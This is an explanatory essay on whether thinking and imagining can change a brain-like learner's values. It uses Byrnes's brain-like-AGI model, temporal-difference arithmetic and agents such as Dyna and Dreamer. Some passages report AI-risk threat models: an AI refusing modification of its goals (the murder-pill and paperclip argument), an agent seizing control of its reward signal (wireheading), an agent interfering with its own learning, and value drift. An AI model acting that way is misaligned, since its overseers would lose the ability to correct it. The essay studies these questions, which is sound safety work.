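# How thinking and imagining can change the values of a brain-like learner

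## How a brain-like learner acquires and stores its values

A brain-like learner is an agent that learns on the same principles as an animal brain. It learns a world-model, a store of concepts that it uses to predict and imagine. It also learns a value function, which rates whatever the agent is thinking about as attractive or repellent. The value function learns from a fixed source of reward, such as the pleasure of sweet food or the unpleasantness of pain. People and other animals are the only examples so far. Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do everything human minds can do, to work in a similar way.

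A brain-like learner's value function keeps learning for as long as the learner runs. It rates every kind of thought, including plans, memories, fantasies and ideas, as well as things seen and heard. So it seems the learner could change what it wants by thinking, just as it can by acting. Whether this happens, and how much, depends on how the learning works, which psychologists can partly test on people. The answer also bears on the old practical question of whether a person can have good reason to refuse to consider an idea.

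*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) gives a detailed account of how a brain-like learner acquires and stores its values. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, wrote it as a series of fifteen posts and has continued to revise it into 2026. The account is a hypothesis about the brain that Byrnes currently believes, and he does not claim that neuroscientists agree with him.

### Two subsystems

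Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they start life with useful content. Those that don't make up the Learning Subsystem, which consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and some smaller parts, and takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its billions or trillions of adjustable parameters (most neuroscientists would say the strengths of the connections between neurons) start at random values, so its signals early in life are of no use to the animal. The series' second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, calls them "random garbage". The subsystem becomes useful by learning during the animal's lifetime.

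The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds what the genome specifies directly. The third post, *Two subsystems*, lists some of its rules: get goosebumps when cold; when undernourished, feel hungry and start rewarding the cortex for finding food. Rules that reward the cortex, like the second one, make up the reward function, the fixed part of the agent whose signals train the value function. In a machine, programmers would write the reward function as code. Byrnes uses it to explain why squirrels and people learn such different things with broadly similar cortices: a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the fall, while a human's rewards high social status, among many other things.

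People want to get out of debt, but debt is a learned concept. The genome cannot contain a rule about it, because the neurons that will represent debt in a given person's cortex are not fixed in advance. Some mechanism has to connect the innate circuits to concepts the person learns later.

Byrnes proposes a bank of small learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes the current thought as input and forecasts one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as sweetness on the tongue or tears. One of them, the value function, forecasts valence, which is how attractive or repellent the thought is to the agent at that moment, all things considered.

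It is uncertain how much of this is true of real brains. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a writer sympathetic to Byrnes calls the theory "far from validated in its details". In its support, the writer cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution put its detailed instructions in those regions and left the cortex as a general learner. But the finding supports the division into two parts only indirectly, and it isn't evidence about whether a daydream can train a value function.

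A young songbird memorises a tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. As it sings, dopamine neurons in its brain respond to whether each note is closer to the tutor's version or further from it. So in at least one kind of animal, a stored memory helps set the reward signal, though in this case the bird is singing aloud and hearing the result.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a post about his revisions, Byrnes names some likely opponents of his view that the cortex learns from scratch. They include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex comes with innate modules. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him, at least on this point. If the opponents are right, some of what people value may come from the genome more directly than Byrnes allows, and thinking might be less able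 to change it.

No brain-like AGI exists. Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a variant of model-based reinforcement learning, which combines learning from reward with planning inside a learned model of the world. He says nobody has invented this variant yet.

### A thought from start to finish

Suppose someone with a free evening thinks of going to the gym. In Byrnes's model, that thought is a pattern of activity across most of the cortex, assembled from concepts in the person's world-model. Perception limits what a thought can contain, so a person sitting at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but cannot think that they are doing it. The value function takes the pattern as input and outputs a guess at its valence. The Steering Subsystem then sets the actual valence. Sometimes it uses the guess unchanged, and sometimes it overrides it because of pain or hunger, for instance,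 or because another Thought Assessor is forecasting something that matters to the body right now.

If the resulting valence is high, the thought persists, brings up further thoughts and begins to control the muscles. If it is low, the thought fades and another takes its place, such as going to the café instead. The two plans cannot both be fully active, because they would need the same neurons in different patterns, so the brain compares them one after the other. Byrnes cites recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze, which show the rats representing one route and then the other.

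The person can do all of this without going to the café, because it gets its valence when they think of it. Strictly, the valence belongs to the thought rather than the café, so the same evening out may be attractive while someone attends to the coffee and unattractive once they attend to the bill.

### The first bite of cake

Byrnes's main example of how a concept gets its valence is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. He describes lifting his first forkful of it with only a mild expectation. If asked, he would have said, and believed, that it would be delicious. But his value function had not yet had a chance to learn a high valence for this cake, so its estimate was low.

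Then he tastes it. One copy of the signals from his taste buds goes to the cortex, where it feeds the world-model. The other goes to the medulla, in the brainstem, where innate circuits respond to the taste and texture by releasing hormones, starting salivation and setting a strongly positive valence.

The gap between the mild guess and the strong result is a prediction error, meaning the difference between the value just estimated and the better estimate that follows. The error changes the value function, raising the valence of the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta", which was active at the time. Credit assignment is the process that determines which concepts gain or lose valence in this way. Two years later, Byrnes finds the mere thought of the cake attractive and drops hints to his family as his birthday approaches.

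In this case the better estimate came from a real taste, but a learner can also correct one guess using its own next guess. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this bootstrapping, and it becomes important when the whole sequence of guesses takes place in imagination.

To a first approximation, the learner assigns credit to whatever thought is active when the error arrives. This happens involuntarily, and the assignment can be mistaken. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, for example, describes a date on which she mistook a fluttering in her stomach for love, then found out later that evening that she was coming down with the flu.

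Several features of the learning process limit such mistakes. A man who is punched in the back while thinking about last night's television programme does not usually come to dread the programme. According to Byrnes, this is because his attention jumps to the pain before most of the learning takes place. Innate restrictions also affect which associations are easy to learn. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but not to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. And the first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit, because once the prediction is right, there is no error left to assign to other concepts.

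What an agent ends up wanting depends partly on what it was thinking about when good and bad surprises came. This applies to means as well as ends. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while, he was taking it out without knowing why. Taking out the phone had acquired a valence of its own. On his account, the value function does not distinguish things wanted for their own sake from things that have merely been useful.

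The account is weaker on how an agent gets from wanting cake to ordering one. Byrnes thinks the value function learns, very early in life, that idle thoughts of a good thing often precede plans to get it, and that plans often precede getting it. Valence then rises at each step from daydream to decision, which pulls the agent towards acting. He concedes that he has no rigorous model of this. An earlier version relied heavily on how strongly a concept is activated. A reader objected that vividly imagining a mouthful of cake surely activates the concept more than looking up the way to a cash machine does, yet looking up the way is more likely to lead to getting cake.

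Byrnes replied that the cortex must carry some signal that separates viable plans from fantasies, though he could not say what it was. He rewrote the passage in January 2026. He thinks fantasies keep some positive valence partly because they sometimes turn into plans, and partly because a fantasy can itself trigger a reward signal. If the second reason is correct, the value function can receive a training signal while the agent is only imagining.

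### Learning that does not stop

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, changes its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned. Using the model after its release changes only its momentary activity. Byrnes contrasts this with a brain, using an example from economics. A learner believes that demand curves usually slope down, then encounters many studies which find that minimum wages do not cause unemployment, and works out a subtler view that fits both. A language model's weights would change if this happened during training, but not if it happened during use. A brain has only one way of working out such a view, and it keeps the result.

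A language model's context window, which holds recent text, is somewhat like a person's short-term working memory. But a person who learned nothing lasting would have complete anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Byrnes doubts that any system could reach AGI without continual learning or something with similar effects. The Asterisk essay describes the knowledge of current AI systems as fixed after training.

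The value function starts out random, for the same reason as the rest of the Learning Subsystem, and only reward gives it content. Byrnes illustrates this with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it. If its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would emit random outputs forever. The value function never finishes learning, because the world-model keeps gaining concepts. People can't like or dislike football before they have the concept of football, but once they have it, the concept can acquire a valence.

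Byrnes does not want an AGI's value function to settle down to the point where its guesses match the reward function exactly. He argues that a perfect match would make the agent want reward itself, giving it a motive to seize control of its own reward signal, which is called wireheading. He calls this a catch-22, because the match still has to be fairly good, or the reward function would have no influence on what the agent wants.

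Continual learning also creates a problem for safety. Byrnes compares an AGI whose motives are good now to a president who takes office sincerely determined to resist corruption. She can take precautions that day, but they can't guarantee that she will still want to resist it later in her term. The AGI would likewise go on reading, thinking and having new ideas, and Byrnes knows of no way to be sure that its motives would still be good six months later.

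### Three things people call values

People use the word "values" for at least three parts of this system. Some mean the reward function, and in that sense nearly everyone values sweet food. Others mean the learned value function, in which prinsesstårta has a high valence for Byrnes and none for someone who has never heard of it. Still others mean the plans a person chooses with the value function's help, such as ordering a cake for next week.

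People easily slip from one meaning of "values" to another, and arguments about whether thinking can change values go wrong when they do. For example, Byrnes has never tried cocaine, but he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, because his reward function would respond strongly to it. Yet he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking some, because his value function has attached almost no valence to it without first-hand experience. People become addicted after using cocaine, not after reading about it.

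Plans can change while the value function stays the same. If the bakery shuts and the customer phones another one, the customer still likes cake as much as before. A mood can temporarily change the valence of a thought, also without changing the value function. Someone with bad nausea may find it unpleasant even to order a cake for next week, because the Steering Subsystem lowers the valence of any thought that seems to lead towards eating. When the nausea passes, the thought is attractive again, even if the value function has learned nothing in between.

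From here on, "values" means what the learned value function holds, and "value change" means a lasting change in it.

### The murder pill

According to a well-known argument, an agent will protect its values if it can. The entry *preference stability*, on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates this with Gandhi, who is offered a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would go on to murder people, and he regards their deaths as bad. He might be content with his new desires after taking the pill, but he makes the decision using the values he has now.

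The argument also applies to bad goals. An AI that chose every action to produce the most paperclips would refuse any modification that removed this goal, because fewer paperclips would result. Goal preservation means acting so that one's future self keeps one's present goals. According to the entry, agents with very different goals would have reason to do this.

Writers on AI risk generally trace the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro. By October 2010 the pill was familiar enough for erratio (2010), a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, to put it in the title of a post, *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*. A commenter, Alicorn, pointed out that the refusal depends on what else the person values. A man who cares about not being deluded might still accept a pill that conflicts with that if he also cares about his family and his depression is harming them. People make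 milder choices of this kind when they travel, study and start families, knowing that these things tend to change what a person wants.

The argument also needs an agent that understands what a given change would do to it. The LessWrong entry allows that a less advanced agent might be unable to tell which modifications would preserve its preferences, even though it would choose such a modification if it could find one. (An agent that did understand its own learning might try to interfere with it, and *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in Byrnes's series, lists this among the difficulties of making an AGI safe.)

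If Gandhi is a brain-like learner, considering the pill might itself change his values slightly. We have so far assumed that they stay the same while he works out the consequences of taking it and compares them with what he wants. But to refuse the pill he has to think about it, and perhaps imagine wanting someone dead. That thought gets a valence like any other, and his value function is still learning while he has it. Any prediction error that arises will therefore change the values he is using to judge the pill.

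Whether thinking can change an agent's values depends largely on whether thoughts can produce prediction errors without an outside prompt, and Byrnes's examples give mixed evidence. Reading about cocaine does not make people want it, but he can make himself cry by imagining kittens shivering in the cold rain, so at least some thoughts activate the innate circuits on their own. It is also unclear in which direction these errors would change values. Most people find it horrible to imagine committing a murder, and if they learn anything from the horror, they may become more averse to murder.

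## How a thought can change the value function, step by step

Imagining a cake, or a murder, can change a learner's values only if it produces a prediction error. Reinforcement-learning researchers have a standard rule for calculating such errors, temporal-difference learning, which compares the value of one moment with the value of the next. When the learner is thinking, the moments are thoughts. The rule has two lines:

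error = reward + γ × V(next thought) − V(current thought)

new V(current thought) = old V(current thought) + α × error

V is the value function's estimate for a thought. The reward is the reward function's output at that moment, which is often zero. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count a little less than immediate ones. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one error moves the estimate. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the better estimate.

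The rule works the same way whether the next thought comes from the eyes or from imagination, so thinking alone can produce an error. This can happen when the next thought is better or worse than the current one, or when it sets off an innate reaction that counts as a reward or a punishment.

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a similar rule. In his model, the value function learns to guess the valence a fraction of a second ahead, for example 0.3 seconds. The innate circuits usually have no independent evidence about how things are going, so they set the valence to that guess. For example, someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater climbs for thirty seconds before anything good happens, and only the guess keeps them going. Once they put the sweater on, its warmth and softness activate innate circuits that set the valence directly. Byrnes calls this an override, and it serves as the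 reward in the formula. He says he has no conclusive proof that the brain contains such circuits, and he has worked through the algorithm only in his head, without simulating it.

### Judging a thought and learning from it

A reader of Byrnes's essays on valence worried that such a system would reinforce itself. If thinking about a person feels good, the brain will do more of it, and the good feeling will seem to confirm that the person is worth thinking about. In Byrnes's example, someone who has enjoyed Tom Hanks's films and impressed friends by quoting them may come to like anything connected with the actor. They might want a Tom Hanks action figure, or treat his opinion on a subject as a reason to agree with him.

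Byrnes replied that the reader was mixing up two processes. The brain uses its value function to decide what to think and do now, and it also changes the value function to make it work better in future. A high valence makes thoughts about Hanks attractive now, but only an error can raise their valence for next time.

The formula is consistent with Byrnes's claim. Suppose a person keeps thinking a thought with a value of 0.8 and receives no reward. The current and next thoughts then both have a value of 0.8. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, so the thought becomes slightly less attractive. Byrnes leaves γ out of his model, which makes the error exactly zero.

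The same applies to unpleasant feelings. As a schoolboy, the psychiatrist David Burns wanted to join the stage crew for a play but was afraid of heights. A teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished. Afterwards he loved climbing ladders.

Byrnes's explanation is that for most of that time the boy's brain both predicted fear and produced it, so the prediction was correct and there was nothing to learn. Learning began when innate circuits returned the boy's heart rate and hormones to normal, which contradicted the prediction. Byrnes once called this explanation "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he believes it.

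If he is right, a wrong valence can last a long time, because any steady guess counts as correct while the innate circuits are adopting it. A person may dread or long for something for years if nothing overrides the feeling.

### Learning from the next thought

Suppose someone is wondering whether to order a cake. The thought of phoning the bakery has a value of 0.2, and it leads to the thought of eating the cake, which has a value of 0.8. The reward is 0 because the person hasn't eaten any cake. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.52. With α at 0.1, the value of phoning rises by 0.052, to 0.252.

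If the person runs through the same two thoughts again, the error is a little smaller because the estimate is already closer to its target. After ten rehearsals, the value of phoning is about 0.54. No number of rehearsals can raise it above 0.72, which is 0.9 times the value of eating the cake. The value of eating the cake stays at 0.8 because the rule changes only the value of the earlier thought.

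This is bootstrapping without any reward. Some AI designs, such as Dyna and Dreamer, learn from imagined sequences in a similar way. The process can also lower values. If the thought of going to the gym keeps leading to the thought of a cold changing room, going to the gym loses value.

As long as the value function stores a separate number for each thought, bootstrapping can pass value from one thought to another but cannot create any. Each new estimate is a mixture of the old one and 0.9 times another estimate, so it cannot exceed the highest existing estimate. If phoning and eating kept leading to each other without reward, and the learner kept updating both, their values would shrink towards zero.

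In textbook examples, value moves back only one step per attempt. Byrnes points out that people can plan a holiday a month ahead. If the brain learned in steps of 0.3 seconds, it would need about ten million holidays to learn to plan that far ahead. He thinks the steps are unnecessary because some concepts stay active for the whole sequence. The idea of going on holiday is in the traveller's mind both when they book the flight and when they reach the beach, so a pleasant surprise on the beach changes the idea's valence directly.

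This should apply to an imagined holiday too. Someone who pictures the trip and finds the last day unexpectedly dreary still has the whole trip in mind, so the idea of going could lose valence straight away, without the thoughts of the hotel and the airport having to lose it first.

### Learning from an innate reaction

The value of eating the cake can also change if the thought of eating sets off a reaction in the body. Suppose the person planning the order has bad nausea, and the thought of eating causes an unpleasant reaction worth −0.5. Suppose also that the daydream ends there, so no further thought adds any value. The error is −0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −1.3, and the value of eating the cake falls from 0.8 to 0.67. After ten such daydreams, the value would be just below zero.

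The nausea accounts for only 0.05 of the first fall in the cake's value. The other 0.08 would have been lost even if the daydream had ended without any reaction, because the textbook rule counts the end of a sequence as zero.

Byrnes's version gives the same total but attributes all of it to the nausea. A textbook value function estimates the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less, while his estimates the next override, whenever that comes. He prefers this because a stubbed toe that hurt for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurt for twenty. Without an override, nothing contradicts the guess, so daydreams that come to nothing need not reduce the value of whatever they were about, as they gradually would under the textbook rule.

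For this to work, the brain has to ignore irrelevant changes of subject. Byrnes imagines doing maths homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, his phone alarm reminds him of an appointment. Whether he welcomes the appointment has no bearing on whether taking the square root was a good idea. He thinks the brain briefly sets its learning rate to zero at such moments, which would also explain how people can drop a plan halfway through and return to it later just as enthusiastic as before.

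In either version, the value changes according to how the reaction compares with the guess, so a pleasant daydream can make its object less attractive. If the thought of eating cake has a value of 0.8, and an imagined mouthful produces a mild pleasure worth 0.5, the error in Byrnes's version is −0.3 and the value drops to 0.77.

Feeling sick is part of the person's current thought, so the value function can also learn that planning to eat is unpleasant when the person is sick, without learning much about cake in general. It is unclear how well real brains separate these two lessons.

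### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Most reinforcement-learning research leaves out innate reactions to thoughts. A program gets its reward for winning at chess or balancing a pole, regardless of what it was computing. Byrnes calls these behaviourist rewards, after the school of psychology that studied only outward behaviour. In *The technical alignment problem*, he notes that standard mathematical descriptions of reinforcement learning do not allow for rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking, such as curiosity.

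Byrnes thinks the designers of a brain-like AGI will need rewards that depend on the AGI's thoughts. A system that inspected those thoughts could contribute to the reward, so that the AGI learned from a bad plan before carrying it out. He expects many such schemes to fail, but he also claims that rewards based only on behaviour always produce AGIs with motives badly at odds with what their designers intended. That claim is much stronger than the observation that people get rewards from thoughts, and it needs a separate defence.

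*Social drives 1*, an essay Byrnes published in 2025, gives an example of a reward that comes from a thought. An important person says something confusing to you, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment. You feel the pleasure when you understand the remark, although nothing outside your head has changed. Similarly, people can feel bad about a friend's suffering when the friend is far away, and someone alone in bed can laugh at a funny memory.

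It is harder to explain how innate circuits could respond to such things, since the genome cannot contain a description of every compliment. Byrnes works through a simpler case. Evolution could give an animal a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one for a spider that has just gone behind the sofa, because no sensory input directly indicates that the spider is there.

Suppose the animal's punishment signal depended only on seeing the spider. The animal might fear the hidden spider for a while, because thinking of a hidden spider is much like seeing one. But no punishment would follow, so the value function would gradually stop assigning a low value to hidden spiders. The animal could then avoid punishment by closing its eyes, even with the spider still there.

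Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this with learned predictors that feed into the reward function. One of these learns to predict the innate alarm triggered by seeing a spider. Because its inputs include concepts, it also responds when the animal only believes a spider is nearby. Its prediction reaches the innate circuits, which send a real punishment signal, so the value function continues to assign hidden spiders a low value.

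In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes had already proposed something similar for thoughts about people. A learned predictor helps activate an innate signal for thinking of another person. This signal can occur when a friend is in the room or when someone is only thinking about the friend, and social rewards can follow in both cases.

So a fixed reward function can send different training signals for the same event, because the predictors that feed into it change with learning. The signal also depends on what the learner is attending to. On Byrnes's account, a friend's suffering is punishing and an enemy's is rewarding, and people can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two. In his example, someone says that Genghis Khan killed a catastrophic number of people but was a talented leader. Byrnes thinks the speaker's innate circuits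 treat Khan as an enemy in the first half of the sentence and as a friend in the second.

There is little direct evidence for this social theory. It requires small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem that nobody has identified. One reader suggested measuring the muscles of people's faces while they switched between admiring and condemning the same person. Byrnes doubted that psychological experiments of this kind would settle much, because he could easily explain either result. This makes the theory hard to test at present. Still, people clearly get pleasure and dread from thoughts alone, whichever circuits are responsible.

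### Which concepts get the credit

A thought usually contains many concepts, so crediting the active thought can favour the wrong ones. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize while thinking of their lucky underwear may become fonder of the underwear, even though their hard work deserved the credit.

Something can be "active" in the brain without being conscious. People who vomit often come to dislike whatever they ate a few hours earlier, even if they have not thought about the meal since. Byrnes, citing a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, says that neurons representing tastes in the insular cortex stay in a special state for several hours after they fire. Nausea can then change the valence of any taste whose neurons are still in that state, without the learner having to recall the meal.

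The brain's wiring also limits which concepts can get credit, because a predictor cannot give credit to a concept that is not among its inputs. Byrnes suggests that rats do not learn to feel sick at a sound because the circuit that predicts nausea gets input from the taste area of the cortex but not from the areas for hearing and sight. Wiring like this would prevent a person from learning some associations by imagining two things together, however often they did so.

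The formula implies that a new predictor gains no value when an earlier one already predicts the outcome correctly, an effect psychologists call blocking. Suppose the value of phoning the bakery has already reached its correct level of 0.72, and the person starts humming a tune whenever they think of phoning. If the tune has no valence of its own, the combined thought still has a value of 0.72, so there is no error and the person does not become any fonder of the tune.

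Byrnes used to describe Barrett's date, when she mistook the first signs of flu for love, as a case of credit assignment working in a funny way. He deleted that description in January 2026 and now thinks her credit assignment worked exactly as it should, but her innate reaction had an odd cause. Imagination could go wrong in this way too. Someone anxious from too much coffee might think about a colleague, feel the anxiety and come to like the colleague less, even though credit went to the active thought as normal.

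Credit assignment probably continues while people remember things. Byrnes suggests that the hippocampus might replay a frightening moment ten more times over the following day or during sleep. An event that lasted a second or two could then train the value function repeatedly. He also thinks people may be able to influence where the credit goes by having the right thoughts at the right time.

### What thinking cannot teach

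The formula shows why reading about cocaine does not make people addicted to it. A plan can only gain value that the imagined outcome already has. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, so his value function gives the imagined high a value of roughly zero. The error is then 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so repeatedly rehearsing the plan does not make him want the drug more.

The rule makes a different prediction for someone who has used cocaine and enjoyed it. Their memory of the drug has a high value, and the thought of phoning a dealer can take on some of that value. So daydreaming about cocaine should be riskier for a former user than for someone who has only read about it.

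Second-hand information can sometimes have a stronger effect. Someone who hears that there is a large spider under the bed may be frightened immediately. In Byrnes's model, this is probably because their predictors already respond to the concept of a spider, whereas nothing has trained a non-user's predictors on the effects of cocaine.

An agent may know that its value function is wrong and still be guided by it. Its world-model might correctly predict that a course of action would bring a lot of reward, while its value function assigns that course a low value. This knowledge does not correct the value function, which still determines which plans the agent pursues.

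Repetition also stops changing the value function once the prediction is correct. Once the thought of phoning the bakery has a value of 0.72, following it with the thought of cake produces no error. Likewise, a familiar daydream that always ends with the feeling the person expects leaves the value function unchanged, even if it is intense.

Fantasy is harder to explain. A reader, Eli Tyre, raised the objection about vivid daydreams and cash machines. If valence depended only on how vividly a thought evoked the cake, the fantasy would always have a higher valence than the thought of running the errand.

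Byrnes replied that the brain can tell the two apart, and that fantasies keep some value because a few of them lead to plans. For example, if one fantasy in ten led to a plan worth 0.72 and the others led to thoughts worth nothing, the value of fantasising would settle at an average of about 0.06. That would make fantasising mildly attractive, but much less so than the plan.

This answer also implies that there may be a limit on how far fantasies can change what people do. If the value function can distinguish fantasies from plans, it could learn to assign a high value to fantasising about cake without making the person any keener to order one. Experiments are needed to find out how much carries over from the fantasy to the plan, and researchers have already used brain scans to study learning from imagined rewards.

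### Ends and means

In the cake example, ten rehearsals changed the value of phoning the bakery, which is a means, but not the value of eating the cake, which is an end. Nausea did change the value of eating the cake. This division, in which bootstrapping changes only means and innate reactions change ends, may not hold in general.

But a means can keep its value after the end has lost value. Suppose the person has rehearsed the phone call ten times and then felt sick ten times while imagining the cake. Eating the cake now has a value just below zero. Phoning the bakery still has a value of about 0.54 because the person hasn't thought about phoning since, so for the moment they are drawn to phoning for its own sake. Thinking the plan through once more would lower the value of phoning only to about 0.48.

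Byrnes used to argue that the brain makes no deep distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. In January 2026, he deleted the passage, saying that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant, but not which parts were which. It is therefore unclear whether he still supports the claim that the value function treats the two alike. His habit of taking out his phone for no reason is still consistent with it.

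*Social drives 1* describes a desire as a concept that was active right before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. On this account, something that began as a means can become an end. Byrnes adds that desires last only if they keep predicting reward. If you do something you like and find it wholly unpleasant and embarrassing, you might try it once more, but probably not ten more times.

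Bootstrapping can change ends more directly when the two thoughts share a concept. The calculation so far gave each thought its own entry in the value function, but a brain-like learner attaches valence to concepts, and both thoughts involve cake. Suppose the value of a thought is the sum of the valences of its concepts. The thought of phoning the bakery consists of "phoning", at −0.2, and "cake", at 0.4. The thought of eating the cake consists of "cake" and "eating", both at 0.4.

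The two thoughts start at 0.2 and 0.8, as before, and the first error is again 0.52. The value of phoning the bakery rises by 0.052, but this time "phoning" and "cake" share the increase equally. The valence of "cake" goes up by 0.026, which raises the value of eating the cake to 0.826, although nobody has tasted anything.

| Rehearsals | Phoning, separate entries | Eating, separate entries | Phoning, shared concept | Eating, shared concept |
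|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Eventually | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

With the shared concept, each rehearsal also raises the target for the next one, so both values climb further than they could before. In this example they eventually settle, but in other cases they don't. Suppose both thoughts consist of the same single concept, which eating the cake activates twice as strongly as phoning does. Then each rehearsal increases that concept's valence by 8%, and the growth never stops.

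Picturing cake does not make people endlessly keener on it, so something must limit this effect in real brains. One limit is eating real cake, because if the first mouthful is worse than the inflated guess, the error is negative and the value comes down. Another may be the brain's ability to distinguish fantasies from plans. But people can imagine achieving some goals, such as revenge or fame, for years without reaching them, so there may be no real experience to correct the value.

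The effect on Gandhi depends on how his innate reaction to the thought of killing compares with his value function's guess. Suppose the guess is −0.9. If he imagines a murder and his reaction is more negative than that, he becomes more averse to killing. But imagined events often produce weaker reactions than real ones. If his horror is only −0.5, the error in Byrnes's version is +0.4, and the value rises to −0.86. He becomes very slightly less averse to the thought of killing, even though he felt only horror. Whether this makes him more likely to take the pill depends on how well his value function distinguishes imagining a murder from planning one.

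## Artificial agents trained on imagined experience or on their own reasoning

The cake example assumed that a learner applies the same update rule to imagined events as to real ones. This is a hypothesis about brains, but in a computer program the programmer chooses whether to do it. Some artificial agents change their value functions whenever they imagine something, while others plan many steps ahead and save none of the results.

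### Learning from simulated steps

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed an agent that learns from imagined steps in 1990 and called the design Dyna. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, describe its original form as a loop:

1. The agent acts, then observes the reward and the state it ends up in.
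2. It corrects its value for that action, using the temporal-difference rule.
3. It records the outcome in its world-model.
4. It picks at random a state it has visited before and an action it has taken there. The world-model predicts the reward and the next state, and the agent corrects its value for that action too. It can repeat this step many times before it acts again.

The second and fourth steps use the same two lines of code, so an imagined outcome counts for as much as a real one.

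Suppose the agent is in a corridor with a reward ten steps away, and all its values start at zero. The first time it reaches the reward, only the last step gains any value, because every earlier step led to a place whose value was still zero. Without imagination, the value moves back one step per trip, and the first step has no value until the tenth trip. With enough imagined steps, the agent can give the whole corridor some value after a single trip. Many of the steps it picks at random to imagine will change no values, so later versions of Dyna keep a queue of steps and start with those that produced the largest errors.

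In the cake example, the imagined cake brought no reward, but Dyna's world-model predicts rewards as well as states, so the agent receives the recorded reward again each time it imagines reaching the end of the corridor. If the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the value of the last step is 0.1 after one real visit and about 0.69 after ten more imagined ones. Further repetition brings it closer to 1 but never above it. An agent like this can learn to value an end more by remembering it, up to the value of the reward it remembers.

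### Planning that changes nothing

A traditional chess program also looks ahead. It works through possible moves, rates the positions they lead to with a fixed formula, plays the best move and discards the ratings. After a thousand games, it still rates every position as it did at the start. If brains worked like this, thinking about the murder pill all day would not change Gandhi's values.

In a 2019 paper cited by Aminmansour and colleagues, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides found that an agent can perform badly if it updates its values with an inaccurate model. They suggested that agents that learn their world-models should simulate forward only to decide what to do next, and leave their stored values alone.

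DeepMind's MuZero falls between Dyna and the chess program. Before each move, it searches through sequences of moves inside its model. It then trains its network on the search results, so that next time the network favours the better moves before any search begins. In Atari video games, the search also supplies part of the target for the value function. In board games, the value function learns from the final result of the game, and the search trains only the choice of moves. Imagined positions therefore affect MuZero indirectly, through the search results for positions that the game really reached.

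In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that, for safety purposes, a brain-like AGI would be more like MuZero than a language model, though not exactly like either. But in his account of the brain, imagined events can train the value function directly, which is closer to Dyna than to MuZero.

### Dreamer

Danijar Hafner and his colleagues have developed Dreamer, a series of agents that learn mostly in imagination. Each agent has a world-model, an actor that picks actions and a critic, which is its value function. To train the actor and critic, the agent starts from a moment in its recorded experience. The actor picks an action, the world-model predicts the next state and reward, and the process repeats from the predicted state. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a preprint on the third version, these imagined sequences are 15 steps long.

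The critic learns from the predicted rewards. Since many consequences come later than 15 steps, it also uses its own estimate of the rewards that will come after the sequence ends, which is called bootstrapping. Here both the events and the estimate come from inside the agent.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version, explains that the world-model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so learning what is valuable does not alter the agent's picture of the world. Imagining also takes little computation, because the agent predicts compact internal states instead of images. A single graphics processor could run 2,500 imagined sequences at once.

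Dreamer's values come mostly, but not entirely, from imagination. The settings in the 2023 preprint include a second training term for the critic, based on replayed experience, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the main term. It is therefore a slight exaggeration when *DiffDreamer* (2026), which applies the method to flying drones, describes the third version's actor and critic as learning entirely from imagined sequences.

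Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that the third version of the method outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. To their knowledge, it was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human play to copy or a graded series of easier tasks.

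Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), is a purer case. It learned from a fixed set of *Minecraft* recordings and never interacted with the game during training. First, its world-model learned to predict the video. Next, the agent learned to predict the actions and rewards in the recordings. The designers then added a value function and trained it on sequences that the world-model generated.

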